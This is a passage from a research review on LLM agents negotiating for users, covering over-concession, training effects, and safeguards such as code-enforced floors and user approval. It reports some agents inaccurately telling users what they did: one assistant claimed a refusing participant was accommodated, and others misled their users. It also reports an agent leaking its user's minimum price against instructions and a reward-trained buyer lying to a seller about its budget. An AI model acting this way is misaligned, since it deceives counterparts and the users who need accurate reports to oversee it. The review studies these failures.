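*LLM Rationalis?*, from December 2025, makes the most direct comparison between models and people. Besides the price-only talks described earlier, it includes negotiations in ordinary language over the same house, with the same seller's minimum of $225,000 and buyer's maximum of $235,000. Human pairs typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini each negotiated against a copy of itself 100 times and typically settled at $225,000, so the seller gained nothing over its minimum. Some seller agents had revealed that minimum early, against instructions.

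The study's rigidity scale misses this failure because it measures how much of the negotiation falls outside the period of fastest concessions, which reflects the timing of concessions and not their size. An agent can score as rigid by holding firm for most of a negotiation and then conceding everything in one step. GPT-4o-mini's seller scored 0.71, slightly more rigid than human sellers at 0.65, but still sold at its minimum price. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer scored only 0.04 in the price-only talks, but paid the lowest possible price.

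The researchers also varied each side's time pressure and alternatives to a deal. When the agents had details of the house and neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-nano typically sold at $235,000, the buyer's limit, in five of six situations. GPT-4o-mini sold at $225,000 in all six. Opening offers were often extreme, even from agents in a weak position. The models tended to settle at one end of the range, but which end depended on the model, so they did not all tend to give in.

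Liang and Xu found similar differences between companies' models in their supply-chain study, published in summer 2026. When copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. With Qwen3-Max, the buyer received 91%. Qwen3-Max was also the weakest seller against other companies' best models, keeping 27% of the gains.

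All nine models tended to divide the gains more evenly than bargaining theory predicts when one side had a stronger position because it lost less from delay. By this standard, the stronger side conceded too much and the weaker side too little. When the seller was patient and the buyer impatient, the buyer got 40% of the gains, although the theory predicts about 13%. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, the buyer got 71%, compared with a prediction of about 91%.

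Some agents hardly yield at all. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell consumer products. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but completed so few sales that this reduced its total profit.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, October 2026) reports an even sharper contrast. One agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, but it was allowed to give money if it judged that reasonable. Another agent asked it for a donation. Across 1,049 games among fifteen agents, the holder gave nothing in 47% and everything in 11%. Grok 4.1 Fast never gave any money.

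The choice of agent holding the money explained 47% of the variation in the amounts, and the choice of agent asking for it explained 2%. When the researchers excluded the most extreme holders, the figures were 22% and 4%. If negotiations work the same way, Ana's outcome depends more on which agent she chooses than on which agent Ben chooses. But the holders were making gifts rather than deals, and giving to a good cause is not clearly a mistake.

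### Whether newer models do better

Newer and larger models are better at avoiding bad deals. In Liang and Xu's study, at least one side accepted a money-losing contract in 19.2% of talks between the older models, 0.6% between mid-range models and none between the companies' best models. In the product sales run by Zhu and colleagues, larger versions of Qwen2.5 also got better prices than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers.

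It is less clear whether each new release gets its user a better share. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.5 obtained 8 percentage points more than GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 obtained 3 points less than Opus 4.6. The models that did so poorly in PrefBench were only weeks or months old at the time.

The newest relevant evidence comes from experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which adding a simulated user raised Claude Haiku 4.5's payoffs by 19.0% but those of the newer Claude Sonnet 5 by only 1.7%. Sonnet 5 may have given up less of the available payoff when it worked alone, or it may have responded less to its user's advice.

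None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. Older testbeds, such as OpenAI's MakeMePay (2023) and NegotiationArena (2024), originally ran on models so outdated that their scores are now only of historical interest.

### Training towards agreeableness

Many researchers suspect that chatbots concede because their developers train them to be pleasant. In a trading game reported in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more coloured chips than they asked for, up to five for one, and sometimes proposed trades that would have cost them money. The researchers suggest that training on cooperative conversations rewards models for avoiding friction. They also mention a passive style and an aversion to unequal outcomes, but they did not test any of these explanations.

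Liang and Xu object that such training should push every company's models in the same direction, whereas the buyer's share ranged from 40% to 70%. This rules out a shared tendency to favour buyers, but the models could still be agreeable. An agreeable model would give way both as a buyer and as a seller, so the effects could cancel out when two copies negotiate with each other.

A few experiments have changed the model's training. After Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant tries to persuade someone and almost never refuses a request, the share of its money that the model gave away rose from 12% to 84%. In the opposite experiment, they trained a smaller model to imitate two agents that never lost, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%.

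Training models to get better deals can have side effects. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), two small models first learned from examples, which made them selective about the deals they accepted. Further training through trial and error biased them towards closing deals. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports a better result from training that combined imitation with trial and error. Before this training, a small model opened at its target price of $209 and eventually paid the full asking price of $275. Afterwards, it was more willing to hold its position and reject bad offers.

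These experiments show that training can create or remove a tendency to give in. To find out whether ordinary chatbot training creates it, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training.

### Instructions to reach agreement

Instructions affect how readily agents settle, as in the simulated legal disputes described earlier, but telling an agent to be less agreeable does not necessarily make it a better negotiator. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), GPT-4o agents with a disagreeable personality still moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, but accepted an offer in only 1%. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) found a similar trade-off with emotions. Buyers instructed to be angry got larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers reached the most deals.

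Pressure to agree cannot explain the PrefBench results, because Lei's instructions told the models not to aim only for immediate acceptance. With longer instructions that explained the task in more detail, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average profit fell from $6,749 to $4,143.

A number in an agent's instructions can weaken its bargaining even when the number is only meant as a limit. Zhu and colleagues gave buyer agents different budgets and told all of them to get the lowest possible price. Buyers with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products. Similarly, an agent told that "Ana can live with seafood" might offer seafood before anyone asks for it.

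### Arithmetic and long conversations

Some bad deals come from poor calculation. Liang and Xu examined 138 loss-making contracts. In 79% of them, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue, which it had to estimate from uncertain demand. In the other 21%, the seller accepted less than its costs. Loss-making contracts were most common with the two models that do not reason step by step, GPT-4o-mini (36%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model in the same older group, was involved in only 2.9%.

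However, better calculation may not win an agent a larger share of the gains. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.2's negotiations shorter but did not significantly change how the two sides divided the gains. In a small PrefBench trial, DeepSeek V4 Pro earned only $5,232 per negotiation with reasoning switched on. None of these studies tested the effect of arithmetic over several issues separately, for example by giving agents the correct score for every offer.

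Agents might also forget their users' goals as a conversation grows longer. None of the studies tested this directly, but much of the over-concession they found happened early. The PrefBench sellers underpriced in their first message. In the donation game, holders that refused the first request most often tended to lose the least overall. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 95% for those whose first gift was above $50. Liang and Xu's best models negotiated for longer than the older ones and created more value. But these talks were all fairly short, so forgetting could still be a problem when an agent has to keep track of 23 wishes over a long group chat.

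### From prices to group plans

Over-concession is harder to measure when a group plans a trip, because the agents have no single range to divide. If Ana's agent gives up her plan for Ben's on the friends' second trip, her score falls from 2 points to 0, although Chloe's plan would have given her 1. Whether the agent conceded too much depends partly on whether Ben's agent would have accepted Chloe's plan, which is worth 0 to Ben.

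Price talks also cannot show the mistake that matters most for a group, which is everyone making concessions that benefit nobody. The car purchase with ten terms is a better model of that mistake, but it had only two parties, each with exact numerical weights. Tiers leave more to interpretation than exact weights do. Friendly messages already seem to cost agents money in price talks, so an agent that has to infer the strength of a wish from its tone may be at least as vulnerable to them.

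Qian and colleagues studied a trading game with three players, the same number as the friends planning a trip. The friends all have to take the same trip, but each trade in the game involved only two players, and the third could not block it. In the version with three kinds of chips, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the maximum possible gains, about the same as human groups at 59%. An agent's over-concession would be hard to see in that figure, because a generous offer could leave one player worse off without lowering the group's total.

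*GroupTravelBench* uses the right kind of preferences, but its simulated travellers yield because they are instructed to. Separately, its coordinators obtained very few compromises. A direct test would give Ana, Ben and Chloe an agent each, let the agents settle on a plan, and then search for other plans that would have been better for some of the friends and no worse for the rest. If the agents settled on Ana's plan, for example, the search would find the trip by train with separate dinners, which is worth one more point to Ana, two more to Chloe, and the same to Ben.

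## Holding an agent to its user's preferences

Comparing the final plan with the alternatives can show that Ana's agent gave up too much, but only after the friends have settled on the plan. To prevent this, developers can put limits in the agent's instructions, add code that checks or chooses its offers, train the model differently, or let Ana make the final decision.

### Written instructions

The easiest remedy is to add a few sentences to the agent's prompt. Ana's agent might have three rules: concede only when another agent asks, never give up a must or a reject, and demand something in return for giving up any other wish. The unwilling travellers in *GroupTravelBench* follow versions of the first two rules, but these are part of the test setup, so the results don't show how well the rules would protect a real user.

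Models obey a written rule best when it is a single number. Nearly every model in *TERMS-Bench* kept to its written price limit. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave buyers a private budget for each of 128 products. The next table shows how often some of the models offered more than their budget and, when they reached a deal, what share of the range between the seller's cost and their budget they kept.

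| Buyer | Offered more than its budget | Share of the range kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.0% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0.0% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.6% | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | 25.4% | 5% |

The best models never broke the rule, but they kept less than half of the range. An agent can even treat its limit as a target. In one negotiation, a version of Qwen3-30B with a budget of $56 opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it raised its offer straight to $56.

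The three rules for Ana's agent are harder to follow than a price limit, and they might not help her. "Concede only when asked" offers little protection, since the other agents lose nothing by asking. If every agent refuses to concede on strong wishes, the friends stay at home, because Ben insists on hotpot and Chloe rejects it. Demanding something in return may not help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents that had to state a trade before each offer reached deals that were no more efficient.

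An instruction also works only if the model recognises when it applies. In a scheduling test by Yang and colleagues, an assistant running on Llama-3-70B, now an old model, had to find a meeting time for several people. Rupert, whose attendance was essential, rejected a proposed slot because of critical system maintenance. The assistant reported that it had accommodated him and finalised the schedule. Telling it never to override a refusal might not have helped, because it wrote as if everyone had agreed.

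### A floor that code enforces

A program can check a deal before the model can accept it. Ana's agent would send each proposed plan to a few lines of code that add up her points and block the plan if the total falls below a floor. The check would limit which plans the model can accept, but not how it argues.

Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, describe this arrangement for a company that needs one item and approaches several sellers at once. A planning program sets a cap on the price. Language models talk to the sellers, and another program checks every offer against the cap before sending it. The best cap is lower when the company approaches more sellers, because it no longer needs any particular one to agree. Xu and Zhu tested the planning program with calculations and simulated orders, but not with language models in conversation.

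Albayaydh and Zhao tested a program that checks each message between language models against the rules of the negotiation before it is delivered, and can repair a message that breaks them. In 30 negotiations per condition, two models reached a deal in about 97% and 93% of free conversations. With a structured protocol, both always reached a deal, which amounts to one or two more deals per model. Adding the checks to the protocol made the outcomes less variable.

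De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*. They treated any offer outside an agent's permitted range as a refusal, which ended that negotiation. This enforces the limit, but the user loses the deal after a single violation. Sending the offer back to the agent for correction would protect Ana just as well and keep the negotiation going.

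A floor prevents losses, but an agent can still concede too much. Liu and colleagues' software intercepted any reply in which the selling model went below its cost, so the seller never lost money. A buyer they had trained still took 84% of the range. Similarly, a floor of zero would let Ana's agent accept Ben's plan, which is worth 0 to her.

Strong models may hardly need a floor when the only issue is price. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain study, loss-making contracts were mainly a problem for the older models. Even for those models, the code enforcing a floor would have needed a good estimate of uncertain demand to recognise a loss. For a holiday, it would need an accurate account of what Ana wants.

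### A floor of zero for three friends

The next table applies a floor of zero to the friends' second trip. The first column of scores uses the benchmark's points, which carry no penalty for an unmet must. The second subtracts 2 points for each unmet must. Each cell lists the scores for Ana, Ben and Chloe, in that order.

| Plan | Unmet must costs 0 | Unmet must costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Train, hotpot, museum | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
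| Train, hotpot, beach | 1, 2, −2 | 1, 2, −4 |
| Train, noodles, museum | 3, −1, 2 | 3, −3, 2 |
| Train, noodles, beach | 2, 0, 0 | 2, −2, −2 |
| Flight, hotpot, museum | 0, 2, 1 | −2, 2, 1 |
| Flight, hotpot, beach | −1, 3, −1 | −3, 3, −3 |
| Flight, noodles, museum | 1, 0, 3 | −1, −2, 3 |
| Flight, noodles, beach | 0, 1, 1 | −2, −1, −1 |

With the benchmark's points, the floor rules out three plans, including the train with noodles and the museum, which would give Ben −1. The flight plan with the same total is still allowed, but Ana gets 2 fewer points and doesn't get the train she wanted.

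The floor protects Ben from this plan only because of the train, which he would merely rather avoid. Getting noodles instead of the hotpot he insisted on doesn't lower his score, because an unmet must counts as zero. If he didn't mind trains, the plan would score 0 for him and pass, even though it meets none of his wishes.

Deducting 2 points for an unmet must corrects this but leaves only one plan, the train with hotpot and the museum. That plan meets all three musts but includes a dish Chloe has rejected. The rule still allows it because the museum makes up for the hotpot in her score. If she is allergic to the hotpot, none of the eight plans is acceptable. The friends could still take the train, visit the museum together and eat separately, which is worth 3, 1 and 2 points to them under either rule.

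An agent can't set the floor from the tiers alone, because they don't show what would make someone stay at home. Ben might happily come along and eat noodles, or he might see no point in a trip without hotpot. Ana's agent could show her a few candidate plans, ask which she would refuse, and have the code block those. For a week-long trip with thousands of possible plans, it would have to ask about conditions instead, such as whether she would come if she had to fly.

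### Code that chooses the offer

In a stricter approach, a program calculates each offer and the model only puts it into words. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (April 2026) develops such a program for freight brokers, who hire carriers to move goods and want to pay as little as possible. The broker's offers start at a minimum rate and rise towards a target along one of the concession curves described earlier.

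The program chooses the shape of the curve from the spread, which is the gap between the minimum and the target as a percentage of the minimum:

β = *c* / spread

The researchers set *c* to 3. With a spread of 1%, β is 3 and the broker concedes early because it has little to gain by waiting. With a spread of 10%, β is 0.3 and the broker holds out.

A change in market prices can move the target mid-negotiation, and the new curve may then fall below the broker's last offer. Suppose the minimum is $2,000, the target is $2,060 and there are ten rounds. The spread is 3%, so β is 1, and the broker offers $2,012 in round 2. Before round 3, the target jumps to $2,200. The broker can now afford to pay more, but the wider spread makes the curve rise much more slowly in the early rounds, and its value for round 3 is only $2,004. Carriers see a lowered offer as bad faith.

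The program avoids this by keeping two counters, one for the round and one for the position on the curve. After a price change, it finds the first position on the new curve where the offer is at least as high as the last one and continues from there. The round counter is unaffected.

| Round | New curve, read by round | Two counters | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2,004 | $2,020 | 5 |
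| 4 | $2,009 | $2,036 | 6 |
| 5 | $2,020 | $2,061 | 7 |

If the target falls below what the broker has already offered, the program repeats its last offer. The paper proves that these two steps prevent reversals however often prices change. In 21,000 simulated negotiations per strategy, the program never reversed an offer. Fixed curves produced between 0.07 and 0.26 reversals per negotiation, and the softest curve produced the most.

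The ban does more to protect the other side's trust than the user's money. When the target falls, the broker stays committed to paying more than it now wants to. Only 30% of the negotiations in which it had to repeat an offer for this reason ended in a deal, compared with 65% overall. That gap probably overstates how many deals the ban prevents, because a lower target makes a deal harder to reach under any rule.

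The researchers also compared the program with a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, that set its own prices. The model closed deals in 70% of negotiations, against 64% for the program, a difference that could be chance. In completed deals, the model saved 64% of the price range and the program saved 69%. If failed talks count as zero, both average about 44%. The model reversed its offers 2.6 times per negotiation, but the researchers deliberately didn't forbid this in its instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written ban would have worked.

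The program's main weakness was in negotiating with carriers that barely conceded. It closed 4% of those deals, while the model closed 33%. This may be partly because the program never reads what a carrier writes, which also makes it immune to messages crafted to manipulate a language model. Ignoring messages would be a serious handicap for the friends, because Chloe's agent might mention an allergy and the program would keep proposing hotpot.

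#### A schedule that is too rigid

Code can bargain much worse than the model it replaces. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (February 2026), Oh, Aghazada and colleagues tested an older method in which the buyer's offers rise in equal steps from half of its budget to all of it. When six recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, bargained over a single product, this schedule reduced the share of talks that ended in a deal from 96% to 36%. Impatient sellers left before the offers had risen enough, and talks with a patient seller went on until they deadlocked. Still, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored better overall with the schedule than without it.

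More adaptable coded agents did well in the freight tournament by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues. Nine language models had to follow the same rules as the coded agents, with hard price limits and no reversals. Against the two strongest coded agents, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a statistically significant margin and won none. One of those two agents calculated the offer with the best expected result, and the other had learned to imitate a stronger strategy's offers.

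The language models were small enough to run on one workstation, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, found a partner only 2.5% of the time because its replies took longer than the 90 seconds allowed. Llama 3.3 earned the highest average profit of anyone in the shipper's role, but its profits varied too much for the lead to be significant.

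#### A record and a rule

*GENEGO* (2026) combines a language model with more structure to address three problems with agents that run on a single prompt: they forget earlier offers, contradict themselves, and give up value to keep the conversation going. Oh and colleagues describe one such contradiction, in which a buyer based on GPT-4o-mini offered $480, dropped to $475 and $450, and then went back to $480.

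The first component is a record of every offer the agent has made or accepted. The second estimates what the other side wants by comparing two items at a time. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, to turn these comparisons into a strength for each item. If food has strength 3 and water has strength 1, the other side should prefer food with probability 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. The third component is a tit-for-tat rule, which makes the agent's concessions depend on the other side's. It includes a walk-away threshold that the agent may not go below.

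In a test with several issues, *GENEGO* averaged 22.0 points per negotiation, compared with 19.1 for an agent that had only a carefully written prompt. It identified the other side's top priority on 97% of turns and the full order of priorities on 82%. Its estimates were right 94% of the time when its confidence was high and 14% when it was low, so an agent could wait for better information when its confidence is low before offering a trade. The 22.0 average is for all three components together, so it doesn't isolate the threshold's contribution.

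Tit-for-tat is hard to apply to three people who share one plan. Suppose Ben's agent gives up the beach and Chloe's agent gives up nothing. Ana's agent could reward Ben by accepting a flight, but that would please Chloe as well. It would have to look for a concession that helps only Ben, such as accepting hotpot, which Chloe rejects.

### Feedback and training on measured results

Instead of restricting the model, researchers can try to make it a better judge of deals. Oh and colleagues built AgoraBench, in which language models buy goods such as cameras and drones in nine kinds of market, some with a single seller or with sellers that may lie. They also devised MERIT, a score for the buyer with three parts, each of which normally lies between 0 and 1:

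- the share of the range between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget that the buyer keeps
- how far the buyer brings the price down from the seller's first demand towards the cost
- how closely the item matches what the buyer originally wanted

The researchers asked 180 people which of two negotiations they thought was better, and chose the weights to fit their answers. Getting the right item had a weight of 1.10, slightly more than the two measures of price, which had weights of 1.01 and 0.88. The score's agreement with people's choices was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

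The researchers then gave the agents the formula as guidance. In one example, a buyer with a budget of $500 faced a first demand of $550 and guessed that the seller's cost was $400. It calculated that a price of $450 would score 0.5 on the first measure and 0.67 on the second. Without the formula, the same model had written that it would "feign disinterest" to see whether the seller would lower the price.

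With a single product, the average score for the six recent models rose from 1.58 to 1.75, and the share of talks that ended in a deal stayed the same. With several products, the average score rose from 1.54 to 1.79, and the share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 92% to 96%. The agents had an advantage because the guidance and the grading used the same formula, but the researchers report that prices and profits show a consistent pattern.

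They also trained GPT-OSS 20B on negotiations that people had preferred. This barely changed its score when there was a single product, but with several products its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65% to 93%. The gain matters for the friends because choosing among several products means weighing a preferred item against a cheaper one.

MERIT's third measure would need changing for a trip, though, because it compares written descriptions of the items by their similarity in meaning. Descriptions of a hotpot with and without shellfish are very similar, but the shellfish could put Chloe in hospital.

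#### Rewarding the price itself

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B by trial and error on 802 products, with a reward that software could calculate from the final price:

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

The buyer earned a reward of 1 for getting the product at the seller's cost and 0 for paying its whole budget or failing to reach a deal. Offering more than the budget ended the talk with a penalty of −1. This penalty worked within a few training steps. The model went over budget in about 10% of talks before training and 0.1% afterwards.

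The model took longer to learn to bargain well. It first learned to open with very low offers. Between steps 12 and 20 its offers were too low, and so many sellers walked away that its average reward stopped rising. It then raised its offers, and lowered them again once it had become more persuasive.

| Buyer | Reward, seller as in training | Deals | Reward, GPT-5.4 as seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
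| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 0.41 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 0.18 | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | −0.27 | 61% |

Against a seller it had not encountered in training, the trained model earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4, even with failed talks counted as zero. But a quarter of its talks failed, compared with about one in eleven for GPT-5.4. The reward included nothing for the seller, so training gave the model no incentive to avoid the seller's losses when a deal fell through.

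The trained model also had no reason to be honest. The untrained model had immediately offered $56 for a product. The trained model opened at $10 for the same product and worked up to $30. It then told the seller, "I can go no higher," although its budget was still $56, and it got the product for $30. This is the same misrepresentation as preference hardening, but here the training rewarded it. A reward could penalize claims that contradict the user's own wishes, but neither study tested this.

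Training also prepares an agent for the situations it has practised. One coded agent in the freight tournament had learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, the share of rounds in which it found a partner fell from 62% to 16%. A second version, which had practised against rivals, found a partner more than 91% of the time, but it set poor prices because the data it received in the market did not match its training data.

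### Asking the user

The last safeguard is the user's approval. *Choose Your Agent* (February 2026) tested how much say people want and how that affects the result. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random.

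Each group played one game with an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could ignore the help on any turn. They could change the advisor's suggestions, but they could only read the delegate's reasons and could not stop it.

| Help available | Would choose it again | Change in the group's share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
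| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21% wanted no help. The changes are percentage-point differences from groups without AI in an earlier study, which achieved 54% of the possible gains. Only the delegate's effect looked like more than chance, and even that is uncertain, because the probability of such a result by luck was 3.3% for that comparison alone but 10% after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons.

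The paper attributes the difference to a "human filter", meaning that players didn't always ask for the AI's advice or follow it. Players asked the advisor for a proposal on 55% of their turns and changed 29% of its suggestions, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only 31% changed their offer, and players kept 96% of their decisions to accept or refuse.

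The filter can't be the whole explanation. The AI-assisted trades that other players accepted had almost the same combined value for the two traders in both kinds of game, 3.20 units in the advisor games and 3.29 in the delegate games. The gap was larger for trades that people proposed without help, which were worth 2.68 in the advisor games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Perhaps players learned from the delegates' offers, or the better bargainers chose to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate. The model's delay also mattered, because it took about 11 of the 60 seconds in a turn and left players less time to consider an advisor's suggestion.

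Players in this game usually had nothing to gain by changing a suggestion, because the model had the same list of chip values. On a real trip, an edit may give the agent new information. Ana might change "campsite" to "hotel" in her agent's draft because she has hurt her back since she wrote her list. An experiment with fixed values has to count such a correction as a loss if it lowers the score.

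The researchers suggest, but did not test, a compromise in which the agent announces a deal and goes ahead unless the user objects within a set time. This would suit minor matters, but Ana might be asleep when the time runs out, so her agent should wait for a clear yes before it accepts a plan without the train.

Ana needs accurate information to decide whether to approve a plan. Agents sometimes misled their own users in Pan and colleagues' experiment, so it would be safer for code to produce the summary she sees. The code could use Ana's original table to list the musts that the plan leaves out and the rejects it breaches. It could also show her the best alternative that another agent has offered.

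### What firmness costs

Each of these safeguards can make an agent refuse more often, and the user may not notice the downside. The researchers tried several values of the constant *c*, which sets how firm the freight program is.

| *c* | Talks ending in a deal | Savings per deal | Savings per talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (firm) | 57.5% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 65.1% | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 6 (soft) | 67.3% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

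The last column, which counts failed talks as zero, hardly changes because the firm broker's better prices make up for its failed talks. The carriers get worse prices and fewer jobs. A company that deals with thousands of strangers might accept this. But the three friends are negotiating with each other over a single trip, and if the talks fail, they all stay home.

Suppose each friend's agent raises its floor from 0 to 1 point, so that nobody comes away with nothing. With the benchmark's points, none of the eight plans meets every agent's floor, and the group loses the 4 points it could have had. If the agents then consider splitting up, the same floor leads them to separate dinners, a better result than any of the eight plans. Whether a higher floor helps therefore depends on whether the agents respond to a refusal by looking for new options or by repeating the old ones.

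Longer talks are less of a drawback for software than for people, but they are still a drawback. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained needed more turns as it became more persuasive. If Ana has to approve each change of plan, longer talks delay her too. Requiring several people's approval also makes failure more likely. If each of the three friends independently turns down a good plan one time in ten, about 27% of good plans will fail.

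Few of the safeguards have been tested with more than two parties, and none in a negotiation like the friends'. The chip game had three players, but each trade involved only two of them. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended its authors' earlier training to a seller with several buyers. The seller had to divide a limited number of messages among private conversations and was penalized for pricing below its cost. Ordinary models tended to settle on whoever made the highest early bid, while the trained seller learned to probe for buyers with larger budgets and made more money than leading models did. But the seller needed only one buyer to agree, whereas the friends must all agree.

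The freight tournament also had many parties in the market but only two in each negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao's three-party task mostly failed, so their checks remain untested with three parties. Yang and colleagues had one assistant schedule meetings for groups of 2 to 20 people who all had to share the result. As the groups grew, the assistant needed more turns and succeeded less often.
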